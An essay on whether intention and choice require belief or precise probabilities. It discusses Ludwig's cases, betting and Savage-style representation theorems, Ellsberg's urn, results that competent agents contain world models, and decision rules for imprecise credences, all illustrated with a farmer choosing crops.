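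One of Ludwig's examples comes from "The Ledge", a short story by Lawrence Sargent Hall. A fisherman takes his son and nephew duck hunting on a rock off the coast of Maine that the sea covers at high tide. Their skiff drifts away, nobody hears their shots, and the water rises in the dark. The fisherman wedges his legs into a crevice and lifts his son onto his shoulders. On Ludwig's reading, the fisherman knows that he and his son will drown, yet he intends and is trying to save the boy's life. Ludwig thinks that calling the man deluded, irrational or merely acting as if he were trying would misrepresent the story.

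One could reply that the fisherman intends to keep his son above the water for as long as he can, which he knows to be possible. Ludwig rejects this description because the father wants his son to live, not merely to die later. But the story leaves some doubt about the father's certainty. He tells the boy that if he falls, the boy should kick off his boots and swim downwind to the island. He may say this only to give his son hope, but he may also think the boy has a slight chance, in which case he meets Pears's condition.

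The other main example has no such ambiguity. An office worker who has never played softball believes he cannot hit a ball 50 metres. A friend insists he could if he tried, so the worker swings as hard as he can to prove the friend wrong, and the ball travels 55 metres. He then finds that he can do it consistently, so the first hit was not a fluke. Ludwig says that the worker hit the ball over 50 metres intentionally, and therefore intended to, although he believed it impossible.

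The worker wants to show that he will fail, so he might intend only to swing as hard as he can. Ludwig replies that the challenge was to show that he cannot succeed even when he tries, so pretending to try would not meet it. Ludwig adds that someone who is really trying uses what she believes is the most effective means, unless she has a reason to avoid it. For example, a lecturer who is due on campus in half an hour and walks, despite having a car outside, is not trying to be on time. The worker passes this test because he takes the best swing he can.

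This reply makes it plausible that the worker tries to hit the ball 50 metres, but not that he intends to. Ludwig infers the intention from the principle that people intend whatever they do intentionally, but Bratman's video games are a counterexample to it. It is also debatable whether the first long hit is intentional, since it surprises the worker and defeats his purpose. The later hits don't help settle this, because by then he no longer believes the feat is impossible.

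Other philosophers stop short of saying that people can intend the impossible. In the 3:16 AM interview *Evidence Agency and Bad Faith*, Marušić says that a person cannot commit herself to doing the impossible because it is not up to her, whereas giving in to temptation is. Núñez (2019) argues in *Intending Recalcitrant Social Ends* that people can intend things they believe to be outside their control, such as what others will do. This claim is weaker than Ludwig's, since a campaigner who cannot control her neighbours' votes may still think that they might vote as she hopes. Speaks discusses a protester who believes that demonstrations never affect public opinion. He says that, to the extent that she believes this, she does not really intend to change anyone's mind by marching.

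### The belief that survives

The counterexamples show that a person can act intentionally without believing that they will succeed. The requirement that they not believe success impossible is much easier to defend, since only Ludwig's two cases threaten it and neither is decisive. Even if Ludwig is right, the person must still have a belief that connects the act with the result.

Ludwig needs such a belief to explain why swinging a bat hard can be an attempt to hit a ball 50 metres, but holding the bat out cannot. On his account, the worker sees the swing as a way of hitting a ball that far, in the sense that it would succeed if things were only slightly different from how he believes them to be. A driver who thinks her battery is too weak but has some reason to try can still try to start the car by turning the key. If she thinks the car has no engine, perhaps she cannot. Someone who sees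 no hope of ending world hunger can try to end it by sending 30 dollars to UNICEF, but not by making coffee.

A person who acts to bring about a further result must therefore believe at least that this sort of act could bring about that sort of result. Someone who idly drums her fingers does so intentionally, but she is not acting for a further result, so she needs no belief about what the drumming will lead to.

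None of this requires a precise credence. A person can believe that turning a key is how one starts a car without any estimate of how often it works. The farmer whose credence in a wet season runs from 0.2 to 0.7 meets Pears's condition for sowing the wet-season crop with the intention of raising a good harvest, because every probability in that range is above zero. He also meets Setiya's condition, because every function in his credal set assigns a higher probability to a good harvest if he sows the seed than if he doesn't.

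With a fixed threshold such as 0.33, there would be no fact about whether the farmer can intend to raise a good harvest, because some of his probabilities are below the threshold and others are above it. That seems wrong, since he may be fully committed to raising one. A farmer whose probabilities range from 0 to 1 is a harder case for Pears, because one function in the set assigns a wet season a probability of 0. But that farmer does not believe that a good harvest is impossible, because all the other functions assign it a probability above 0.

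## Whether every choice reveals a probability

A farmer who can say only that the probability of a wet season is between 0.2 and 0.7 still has to sow something. The modern argument that acting requires belief starts from this necessity:

1. A person who has to act cannot avoid choosing, because doing nothing is also a choice.
2. Every choice is in effect a bet on how the world will turn out.
3. A person who takes a bet treats the event that would win it as having some probability.
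4. Therefore everyone who chooses has, or behaves as if she had, a probability for each state that matters to the choice.

The conclusion has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, a choice only sets a rough limit on a probability. For example, sowing the wet-season crop suggests that the farmer thinks rain is at least as likely as not. On the strong reading, the chooser has a single probability for each state. Only the strong reading conflicts with imprecise credences.

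### Measuring belief by bets

Ramsey, who proposed measuring belief by betting odds, wrote that "all our lives we are in a sense betting". A person who walks to the station is betting that a train will run, and she would stay at home if she thought it unlikely enough. Money is a poor unit because an extra pound matters less to someone who has many, so Ramsey first built a scale of utility. He looked for a proposition that the person does not care about for its own sake and believes to degree one half. She believes it to that degree if she prefers one prize to another, but does not mind whether she gets the better prize if the proposition is true and the worse one if it is false, or the reverse. Her choices among gambles on that proposition then show how much more she values some prizes than others.

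Once he has the scale, Ramsey looks for a sure prize that she values exactly as much as a gamble on the proposition he wants to measure:

credence = (utility of sure prize − utility if the gamble loses) ÷ (utility if it wins − utility if it loses)

Suppose a farmer is indifferent between a certain harvest worth 8 and a crop that yields 20 if the season is wet and 0 otherwise. The farmer's credence in a wet season is then 8 ÷ 20 = 0.4.

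In the 1930s the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event by a price. Suppose the farmer must name a price for a ticket that pays £1 if the season is wet, and someone else will then decide whether he buys or sells it. If he names 40p, his probability is 0.4. De Finetti proved that anyone whose prices break the laws of probability can lose money whatever happens. For example, a farmer who prices a wet-season ticket and a dry-season ticket at 60p each could have to pay £1.20 for a pair that is certain to return £1.

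Both methods yield a single number because they require the person to supply one. A farmer whose credence runs from 0.2 to 0.7 might buy the ticket for less than 20p, sell it for more than 70p, and refuse to trade at prices in between, but de Finetti's rules do not let him refuse. Ramsey's method requires a point of indifference, and this farmer may have none. The expected utility of the wet-season crop runs from 4 to 14 across his credal set, so he may have no settled preference between that crop and any sure harvest worth between 4 and 14. If someone makes him name a price, he may say 45p, but his answer does not show that he had that number before he was asked.

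### Savage's theorem

In 1954 Savage derived probabilities from preferences between acts, without assuming a scale of utility or any known odds. Most of the dispute has been over two of his assumptions. The first, completeness, is that a person comparing any two acts either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The second, the sure-thing principle, is that a preference between two acts depends only on the states in which their outcomes differ. For example, if hail would ruin every crop equally, a farmer should choose between crops by what they would yield without hail. His preference should not change if an insurer promises him the same compensation for hail whichever crop he sows.

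Savage also assumed that preferences are transitive, that an outcome is equally desirable in every state, and that a person's choice of which event to bet on does not depend on the size of the prize. With some further technical assumptions, he proved that such a person behaves as if she were maximising expected utility. Her preferences fit exactly one probability function and, apart from the choice of zero and unit, exactly one utility function.

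The theorem yields a unique probability function because it assumes preferences among all of Savage's acts, which include every way of assigning outcomes to states, whether or not anyone could perform them. *Rationality of Belief* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler 2004) shows how quickly the number of acts grows if a state specifies what every available act would bring about. If the farmer can sow any of four crops, and each would produce either a good harvest or a bad one, there are 2⁴ = 16 states and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 conceivable acts. One of these acts yields a good harvest only in the state where all four real crops would fail. The theorem requires the farmer to have a preference, or be indifferent, between the two acts in each of more than two billion pairs. Sowing one crop reveals at most how the farmer compares it with the other three.

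Gilboa and colleagues also doubt that an observer can tell which states a person has in mind. If Mary leaves her job for another, she may have considered her future salary, her new colleagues, her employer's finances or how much promotion would depend on effort. Each set of considerations gives a different model of the same decision, with different unobserved preferences for the observer to fill in.

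### The hardy crop fits no credence

Some choices fit no probability at all, provided that the utilities are fixed. Let p be the probability of a wet season. The expected utilities of the farmer's three main crops are:

- wet-season crop: 20p
- dry-season crop: 20(1 − p)
- hardy crop: 8

The first two always add up to 20, so at least one of them is 10 or more. So for any value of p, at least one seasonal crop beats the hardy crop by at least 2. If the farmer sows the hardy crop, we cannot represent him as maximising expected utility, whatever credence in a wet season we assign him.

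The farmer may still have a reason to choose the hardy crop. Its worst outcome is better than that of any alternative, so it is the choice under maximin. The second step of the argument from forced choice fails here, because the hardy crop has the same outcome in both states and choosing it is not a bet on either.

An observer could change the utilities to keep the claim that the farmer behaves as if he had a probability. If the hardy harvest were worth 11 instead of 8, sowing it would maximise expected utility for any p from 0.45 to 0.55. But the 8 represents how the farmer compares the hardy harvest with a lottery between the best and worst harvests, and he may stand by that comparison. If observers may adjust the utilities to fit each choice, they can find a matching probability much more easily, but they learn much less about the chooser from it.

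### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Ellsberg published a case with a single urn in which changing the utilities does not help. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person chooses between bets A and B, and then between bets C and D.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
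| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C, choosing the bet with known odds each time. A wins with probability 1/3 and D with probability 2/3. If these people had a probability for each colour and preferred the likelier win, choosing A would imply that their probability for black is below 1/3, and choosing D would imply the same for yellow. But the probabilities of black and yellow add up to 2/3, so they cannot both be below 1/3. Only two prizes are involved, so the conflict remains however much these people value $100.

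The preferences also violate the sure-thing principle. If the ball is yellow, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. If it is any other color, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D.

A credal set accommodates both preferences. If the probability of black may be anything from 0 to 2/3, the lowest probability of winning is 1/3 for A, 0 for B, 1/3 for C and 2/3 for D. Someone who ranks bets by these lowest values will choose A over B and D over C. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved in 1989 that people whose preferences satisfy weaker axioms than Savage's behave as if they had a set of probability functions and judged each act by its lowest expected utility. So if behaving as if one had a single probability function is evidence of precise credences, behaving as if one had a credal set is at least as good evidence of imprecise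 ones. Gilboa and colleagues stress that neither representation has to describe what goes on in a person's mind.

Ellsberg's case refutes the claim that everyone behaves as if they had precise probabilities. Many economists accept this but maintain that a rational person would behave that way, and would revise her choice of A or D once she saw the conflict. They therefore need an argument for Savage's axioms. Gilboa and colleagues report that defenders typically justify completeness on the ground that one must make a decision. But a person who has to take one of two bets may pick one without preferring it or being indifferent between them.

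### The complete class theorem

The complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, supports the claim about rational people without assuming complete preferences. An option is admissible if no alternative does at least as well in every state and better in some. According to the theorem, under certain technical conditions and if the agent can randomise, every admissible option has the highest expected utility for some probability over the states. So under these conditions, an agent whose choice fits no probability has chosen an inadmissible option.

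The hardy crop illustrates the theorem. The farmer could toss a fair coin, sowing the wet-season crop on heads and the dry-season crop on tails. Whichever season comes, he then has an even chance of 20 or 0, so his expected utility is 10, compared with 8 for the hardy crop. His utilities imply that the hardy harvest is as good to him as a 40 per cent chance of the best harvest, and the coin gives him a 50 per cent chance. He needs no opinion about the weather to see that the coin toss is better.

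But he may not follow the coin's result. Once it lands heads, he faces the wet-season crop and a possible harvest of 0, and if he still cares most about the worst outcome, he will want to ignore the coin and sow the hardy crop. The theorem counts against him only if he treats a lottery the same way before and after the coin lands. And if he cannot randomise, the hardy crop is admissible, since none of the other three crops does at least as well in both seasons.

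According to the theorem, an admissible option is best under some probability, but the theorem does not identify which probability the agent should adopt. The wet-season crop is best for any p of at least 0.5, and the dry-season crop is best for any p of at most 0.5. A farmer with no view about the weather can therefore satisfy Wald's condition by picking either crop on a whim. Defenders of precise probability nonetheless infer from the theorem that a rational agent should have a probability and maximise expected utility with it.

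### Having a credence and behaving as if one had it

An observer can often fit probabilities to an agent that has none. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that acts at random. An observer may be able to represent this agent as maximising expected utility, for instance by supposing that it values all outcomes equally. But the agent needs no information about its surroundings to act at random.

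In *Rationality of Belief*, Gilboa and colleagues argue that in unfamiliar situations belief has to come before preference. A driver who fastens her seat belt only on motorways may notice the habit and infer that she thinks serious accidents are more likely there. But if someone offers Bob a choice between a sure prize and a gamble on a nuclear war in Asia within five years, he has no preference until he has thought about how likely such a war is. If his evidence does not give him a probability, he cannot infer one from his preferences, because he has not formed them yet.

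They also deny that satisfying Savage's axioms makes beliefs rational. They imagine a graduate student who is certain that he is one of the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he concludes that his professors are not clever enough to appreciate him. He may satisfy every axiom and update his beliefs by the standard rule, but he is still deluded.

In *Should you go with your best guess?*, an essay on a discussion forum, Anthony DiGiovanni separates three things that the betting accounts treat as the same. The first is a credence, which he takes to be the weight a person gives a possibility because of how plausible she finds it, and which she uses to decide what to do. The second is the odds she would accept, which she decides on partly in response to her credences. The third is the probability function in Savage's theorem, which summarizes her preferences and need not match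 any weight she has given to a possibility.

### The exchange over forced choice

DiGiovanni's main example is a person who wonders whether campaigning for a pause in AI development would make a global catastrophe less likely. A pause might give safety researchers time to catch up, or it might give time to developers who ignore it. After much thought, she cannot say that either effect is more likely, and they do not seem equally likely either. If pressed, she would guess that the pause reduces the risk. Defenders of best guesses argue that she must either campaign or not, so her decision will express a probability whether she admits it or not.

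DiGiovanni replies that when someone is pressed for a definite answer, her answer shows only that she prefers it to the other definite answers, not that she should believe it rather than suspend judgement. Her beliefs about the consequences may also rule out only some options, and she can then choose among the rest by her moral duties or decide to investigate further. Her choice would then not reveal what she thinks the consequences will be.

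One objection is that utility should already include all of these grounds. If a small extra consideration decides between two crops, the farmer must have thought them almost equally good, which would put his credence close to 0.5. To test this, suppose the wet-season crop improves by 1 in each season, so that it yields 21 or 1. A farmer with a credence of exactly 0.5 valued the two seasonal crops equally, so he must now prefer the improved one by 11 to 10. For a farmer whose credence runs from 0.2 to 0.7, the improved crop has an expected utility of 5 at the low end and 15 at the high end, while the dry-season crop has 16 and 6. The improvement does not settle this second farmer's choice, although both farmers might have sown the same crop before it.

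Defenders of expected utility have another explanation for such behaviour. A person with precise credences might toss a coin between two similar options, and ignore a small improvement to one of them, because working out which is better would take more effort than it is worth. This is plausible for a choice between two meals, but less so when the stakes are high enough to justify any amount of further thought and the person still cannot compare the options.

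A more practical defence of best guesses is that they often succeed. DiGiovanni quotes a writer named Lewis, who argues that because forecasters' exact estimates on hard geopolitical questions do better than chance, our guesses about which actions are better will too. DiGiovanni answers that suspending judgement differs from guessing at random, so showing that estimates beat random guesses does not refute it. He also knows of no evidence that adding ever more decimal places improves forecasts. The forecasting record does count against very wide ranges on questions like those forecasters have answered, but it is compatible with narrower ranges.

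Critics of imprecise credences can then respond with the complete class theorem. If a decision rule for imprecise credences makes choices that no probability fits, the theorem implies that an agent who can randomise could have done better. If the choices do fit a probability, critics ask why the agent should not adopt it. Defenders reply that the theorem constrains what people choose, not how they decide. If the farmer may randomise, even maximin selects the coin toss between the seasonal crops, which also maximises expected utility at a credence of 0.5.

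Critics answer that this match can disappear when the agent makes several choices. Suppose the farmer will be offered one of two improved crops, each with probability one half, and can take either that crop or the coin toss. The wet-season crop is worth 21 in a wet season and 1 in a dry one, and the dry-season crop is worth 1 in a wet season and 21 in a dry one. If he waits for the offer and then applies maximin, he takes the coin toss whichever crop he is offered, because its expected utility is 10 in either season and each improved crop could yield only 1. A plan of always taking the improved crop has an expected utility of (21 + 1) ÷ 2 = 11 in either season.

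The farmer can avoid this loss by applying maximin once to his whole plan, before he knows which offer he will get. His plan then fits a credence of 0.5 again, but as a by-product of comparing plans by their worst results. He never judged that 0.5 was the right probability of rain, though the critic sees this as a merely psychological difference between him and someone who did.

### What a competent agent's choices reveal

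Savage's theorem concerns consistency, and a consistent agent can still have inaccurate beliefs. Richens and colleagues prove, without assuming Savage's axioms, that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps, it must have a predictive model of its environment. They also prove that an observer can extract this model from the agent's choices.

In the paper's setting, the environment is always in one of finitely many conditions, and the agent can see which. The paper calls these conditions states, but unlike Savage's states, they can be changed by the agent's acts. Each act moves the environment to a new condition with a fixed probability, called a transition probability. The agent has at least two acts, can get from any condition to any other, and does not randomise. A goal is a sequence of stages, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher,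 or a choice between several such sequences. The number of stages is the goal's depth.

For every goal up to some depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability any agent could achieve. Here δ is the agent's failure rate, so an agent with a δ of 0.1 achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible success rate on each of these goals.

An observer can recover a transition probability by giving the agent a compound goal that amounts to a bet. Suppose a robot must push a sticking door ten times, and the door swings shut again whenever it opens. The robot's first move commits it to one of two goals, either that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. If each push has a 70 per cent chance of opening the door, the probability that it opens more than six times is 0.65, so a perfect agent commits to "more than six" when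 r is 6. The probability that it opens at most seven times is 0.62, so the agent commits to "at most seven" when r is 7. An observer who raises r one step at a time sees the robot switch at 7, and can infer that the door opens on between about 65 and 74 per cent of pushes.

With more stages, the observer can locate the probability more exactly. If p is the true transition probability, the error in the estimate satisfies:

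|estimate − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

When a transition has a probability p of 0.5, the estimate of p from an agent's choices is off by at most 0.075 if the agent has a failure rate of 0.1 on goals of up to 101 stages. With the same failure rate at 1,001 stages, the error is at most 0.024. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, the error at 1,001 stages is at most 0.071. But when p is 0.001, the bound for a failure rate of 0.1 at 101 stages is nearly 0.005, almost five times p, so a competent agent may know very little about unlikely transitions.

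Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 conditions and five acts. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumptions. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

This result is much stronger than the argument from forced choice because it connects an agent's choices to how its environment actually works. But it covers only agents that already succeed, and the farmer who is new to the district may not be one of them. The bound also allows a range of values for each probability, so the theorem does not show that a competent agent needs an exact number.

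Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy, the rule that selects an act given its history and goal, contains the information in a model. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. They also describe a variant that recovers the agent's own view of its environment, accurate or not. This variant assumes that the agent has such a view and acts on it fairly consistently, so it cannot establish that every agent has one.

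### One-step goals and later results

Richens and colleagues prove that their result does not extend to agents whose goals concern only the immediate result of the next act. Such an agent needs to know which act is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is to succeed. It would push the left-hand door if that door opened more often than the right-hand one, whether both opened nearly always or hardly ever. Even perfect performance on one-step goals therefore puts no limit on any single transition probability. Similarly, a farmer who sows once and then harvests can choose well between the two seasonal crops knowing only whether a wet season is more likely than a dry one.

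Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, later extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided their failure rate is below one half. An agent with a failure rate of one half could answer every compound goal by tossing a coin, so its choices would reveal nothing. He also shows that the observer needs only goals that offer two sequences of stages, rather than the huge number offered by the original goals.

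Cifuentes's version covers even agents that cannot fully observe their environment, including those that may be unable to tell any two conditions apart. This is possible because he defines goals by what actually happens, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. The goals have no time limit, so after committing to one side of the bet, the agent can do as well as possible by acting at random until the required attempts have taken place. It only needs to know which side is likelier to win. If the goals were defined by the agent's observations instead, an agent that always saw the same thing could be optimal without knowing anything about the world behind those observations.

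Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the requirement that an agent succeed reliably on every goal with the requirement that it perform well on average. He also proves that, under partial observation, an agent that performs well must remember the differences between past experiences that matter to its bets. His analysis shows why an agent can be competent without making fine judgements of probability. Suppose two opposite bets would succeed with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. An agent that always takes the worse bet loses only about 4 per cent of its possible success. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, it loses a third. To perform well, an agent must therefore get the lopsided bets right, but it can be vague about close ones. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions that its goals never test.

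Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether any realistic agent meets the original assumption. They prove that if an agent responds only to its current condition and goal, and is not optimal, it cannot keep its failure rate below any fixed level short of 1 on goals of every depth. They therefore look for guarantees about one transition at a time. An agent that does well on goals that depend on a particular transition must have accurate information about that transition, even if it is wrong about the rest of the world. Their procedure checks the agent's choices against the true probability, so only someone who already knows that probability can use it to examine the agent.

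An agent with a single objective reveals far less than one that can pursue many goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an observer who starts with no information about an environment and learns which policy is best for one reward function. If the environment has n conditions and the agent has m acts, the observer gains exactly n log₂ m bits of information. For an environment with 20 conditions and five acts, that is about 46 bits. Fully describing the environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities, so the observer gains on average about a fortieth of a bit for each. In the farmer's problem, an observer who learned that the wet-season crop has the highest expected utility would learn only that the probability of rain is at least one half.

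## Decision rules that need no precise probability

A farmer who cannot say whether rain is more likely than drought cannot use expected utility to choose between a wet-season crop and a dry-season crop. He could still choose by one of several other decision rules, some of which ignore probabilities while others use a range of them.

### Choosing without any probabilities

Maximin compares acts by their worst outcomes:

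worst case(act) = lowest utility that the act yields in any state

The farmer chooses the act whose worst case is highest. Minimax regret instead compares acts by how far they could fall short of the best act for the season that arrives:

regret(act, state) = highest utility available in that state − utility of the act in that state

Under this rule, the farmer chooses the act whose largest regret is smallest. If he sows the hardy crop and the season is wet, he harvests 8 when he could have had 20, so his regret is 12.

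| Crop | Wet season | Dry season | Worst case | Regret if wet | Regret if dry | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet-season crop | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Dry-season crop | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Hardy crop | 8 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Weak wet-season crop | 12 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 19 | 19 |

Both rules select the hardy crop here, but they can disagree. Suppose the seed merchant has no dry-season seed. The best possible harvest in a dry season is then 8, so the largest regret drops to 8 for the wet-season crop and the weak wet-season crop but stays at 12 for the hardy crop. Minimax regret now excludes the hardy crop, while maximin still selects it.

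To use maximin, the farmer only has to rank the outcomes from best to worst. Minimax regret also requires him to judge how much better one harvest is than another, because regrets are differences between utilities.

### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Suppose again that the farmer's credence in a wet season runs from 0.2 to 0.7. The expected utility then runs from 4 to 14 for the wet-season crop, from 6 to 16 for the dry-season crop, and from 3.2 to 8.7 for the weak wet-season crop. The hardy crop has an expected utility of 8 at every credence in that range. In the formulas below, EU(A) is the expected utility of act A, and p is a probability function in the credal set.

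Interval dominance compares the ranges as wholes:

exclude A if, for some act B, lowest EU(B) > highest EU(A)

The hardy crop has the highest minimum, at 8. Every other crop has a maximum above 8, so interval dominance excludes nothing. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, gives an example in which the rule excludes one of six bets on a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28 and 70 per cent. The excluded bet has an expected utility of at most 2.3, while another bet guarantees 2.35. The rule's main advantage is speed. With 100 acts, it takes 200 calculations of a lowest or highest expected utility, whereas comparing each act with every other takes 9,900. A person can therefore use it to exclude poor acts before applying a stricter rule.

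Maximality compares two acts at a time under each probability:

exclude A if, for some act B, EU(B) > EU(A) under every p

The wet-season crop has a higher expected value than the weak wet-season crop at every probability in the farmer's range, so maximality excludes the weak crop. Interval dominance did not exclude it because the two crops' ranges of expected value overlap. Maximality permits the hardy crop because no single rival beats it at every probability in the range. The wet-season crop beats it only if p is above 0.4, and the dry-season crop beats it only if p is below 0.6.

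E-admissibility, which Isaac Levi proposed, is stricter:

permit A if, for some p, EU(A) ≥ EU(B) for every act B

Each of the two seasonal crops is best over part of the farmer's probability range, and at every probability in that range at least one of them beats the hardy crop, so E-admissibility permits only the seasonal crops. Maximality also permits the hardy crop, because neither seasonal crop beats it across the whole range.

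Γ-maximin applies the idea behind maximin to expected utilities:

choose the act with the highest value of lowest EU(A)

The lowest expected utilities are 4, 6, 8 and 3.2, in the order of the table, so the farmer sows the hardy crop. If he knew nothing about the season and his credence ran from 0 to 1, each crop's lowest expected utility would equal the utility of its worst outcome. Γ-maximin would then be the same as maximin.

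Some people may not want to judge an act only by its lowest expected utility. The philosopher Seamus Bradley (2015), in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, describes a family of rules based on a proposal by the economist Leonid Hurwicz:

value(A) = α × lowest EU(A) + (1 − α) × highest EU(A)

Setting α to 1 gives Γ-maximin, and setting it to one half gives the midpoint rule. Under the midpoint rule, the wet-season crop is worth 9, the dry-season crop 11, the hardy crop 8 and the weak wet-season crop 5.95. The farmer therefore sows the dry-season crop, as he would for any α below 0.8. With only two states, the midpoint rule always agrees with a precise credence in the middle of the range, which here is 0.45, so a critic could fairly say that a farmer who follows the rule acts as if he had that precise credence.

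Few people seem to choose as cautiously as Γ-maximin requires. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed how 154 people divided money among three assets, only one of which had a known probability of paying out. The weight on the worst case that best fitted their choices was usually just above one half. A weight of exactly one half amounts to treating the two unknown probabilities as equal. A weighted rule of this kind explained the choices of 43 per cent of participants better than a single probability function did, while the single function did better for 45 per cent.

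Bradley also suggests a version of minimax regret for credal sets. For each probability in the set, the farmer works out how far each crop's expected utility falls short of the best crop's. The rule permits the crops whose largest shortfall is smallest. The largest shortfall is 8 for both the hardy crop (compared with the dry-season crop, if p is 0.2) and the dry-season crop (compared with the wet-season crop, if p is 0.7). The other two crops could fall 12 or more short, so the farmer may plant either the hardy crop or the dry-season crop.

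| Rule | Probability of a wet season | Permissible crops |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Not used | Hardy |
| Minimax regret | Not used | Hardy |
| Interval dominance | 0.2 to 0.7 | All four |
| Maximality | 0.2 to 0.7 | Wet-season, dry-season, hardy |
| E-admissibility | 0.2 to 0.7 | Wet-season, dry-season |
| Γ-maximin | 0.2 to 0.7 | Hardy |
| Midpoint rule | 0.2 to 0.7 | Dry-season |
| Minimax regret for credal sets | 0.2 to 0.7 | Dry-season, hardy |

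Troffaes proves that maximality permits every act that E-admissibility permits and every act that Γ-maximin selects. But Γ-maximin can select an act that is not E-admissible, as it does with the hardy crop.

### The dispute over the hardy crop

In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003) illustrate the conflict with three bets. The first pays 1 in one state and nothing in the other, the second pays the reverse, and the third pays 0.4 in both. The probability of the state in which the first bet pays is between 0.25 and 0.75. Γ-maximin requires the third bet, E-admissibility forbids it, and maximality permits all three. Multiplying these payoffs by 20 gives the payoffs of the farmer's three main crops.

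The argument for E-admissibility is that a farmer who follows Γ-maximin sows the hardy crop even though he knows it is not the best choice under any probability he takes seriously. Under each probability in his credal set, one of the seasonal crops has an expected utility at least 2 higher. He can reply that he does not know which seasonal crop is better, and that choosing the wrong one could leave him with an expected utility of only 4 or 6. Since his utilities already reflect his attitude to known risks, this is a reason to sow the hardy crop only if it makes sense to be extra cautious when probabilities are unknown.

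The coin toss between the seasonal crops is better than the hardy crop at every probability of rain, which further supports E-admissibility. Troffaes makes the same point about the bet that guarantees 2.35. Γ-maximin selects this bet and maximality permits it, but taking one of the other bets with probability one fifth and another with probability four fifths has an expected payoff of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

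No mixture can beat an E-admissible act in this way. Under the probability at which the E-admissible act is best, no act in the mixture has a higher expected utility, so the mixture's expected utility, which is an average of theirs, can't be higher either.

If an agent can randomise freely, the dispute largely disappears. Peter Walley proved that maximality and E-admissibility then permit the same acts if the credal set is convex and closed. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members, and a closed set includes its own boundary, as the range from 0.2 to 0.7 does when it includes both endpoints. Since maximality permits whatever Γ-maximin selects, Γ-maximin can no longer select an act that E-admissibility forbids. The conflict returns if the agent cannot randomise or would not abide by the result.

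Bradley's main objection to E-admissibility is that whether it permits an option can depend on which other options are available. If the merchant sells only hardy seed and wet-season seed, the hardy crop is E-admissible, because it is better at any p below 0.4. If he sells only hardy seed and dry-season seed, the hardy crop is again E-admissible, because it is better at any p above 0.6. But if he sells all three, E-admissibility rules out the hardy crop. Bradley thinks this is odd, because a diner who would accept steak from a menu of steak and fish, and from a menu of steak and chicken, should also accept it from a menu of all three.

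Schervish and colleagues regard the same feature as a strength. Because E-admissibility does not reduce to comparisons between pairs, it can distinguish some credal sets that pairwise rules treat alike. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues more generally that someone responding rationally to unknown probabilities aims for robustness, which depends on the alternatives available. The farmer's case lends this argument some support. When only one seasonal crop is on sale, the hardy crop might be the best choice, but when both are on sale, he knows that one of them is better than the hardy crop.

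Γ-maximin is inconsistent in a different way. In another of Bradley's examples, a person who knows nothing about a coin's bias chooses between two bets on it. The first pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails, and the second pays £2 on heads and £8 on tails. Γ-maximin selects the second bet because its worst payoff is £2, while the first bet's worst payoff is nothing.

Now suppose her bet counts only if a fair die lands odd, and that if the die lands even, she gets £6 on tails whichever bet she chose. The first bet now has an average payoff of £5 if the coin lands heads and £3 if it lands tails, while the second averages £1 on heads and £7 on tails. Γ-maximin selects the first bet. Her choice has changed because of a payment that is the same for both bets, which violates the sure-thing principle. E-admissibility avoids this reversal. Seidenfeld has also argued that Γ-maximin goes wrong when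 an agent makes several choices in sequence.

Levi combined the two rules. As Bradley describes the combination, the farmer first discards any crop that is not E-admissible and then uses Γ-maximin to choose among the rest. He would sow the dry-season crop, whose lowest expected utility is 6, rather than the wet-season crop, whose lowest is 4. But if the merchant sold only hardy and dry-season seed, both crops would be E-admissible and the farmer would sow the hardy one. Adding wet-season seed would then make him switch to the dry-season crop, although he does not buy the new seed.

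Bradley finds a flaw in every rule stricter than maximality. He concludes that a rational choice must satisfy maximality, but that satisfying it is not enough to make a choice reasonable.

### Keeping to the status quo

The economist Truman Bewley had a different way to settle choices that a credal set leaves open. In a paper that he first circulated in 1986, Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, drew on Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they do not. A person with Bewley's preferences ranks one act above another only if every probability agrees:

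prefer B to A if and only if EU(B) > EU(A) under every p

Maximality uses the same comparison, which leaves many pairs of options unranked. Bewley therefore adds an assumption, which he calls inertia, that a person gives up the status quo only for something she prefers to it.

The farmer's choice now depends on what he had already planned to sow. If he had planned to sow the wet-season, dry-season or hardy crop, he keeps to his plan, because no alternative is better at every probability in his range. If he had planned to sow the weak wet-season crop, he switches to the wet-season crop, the only one that is better at every probability in that range.

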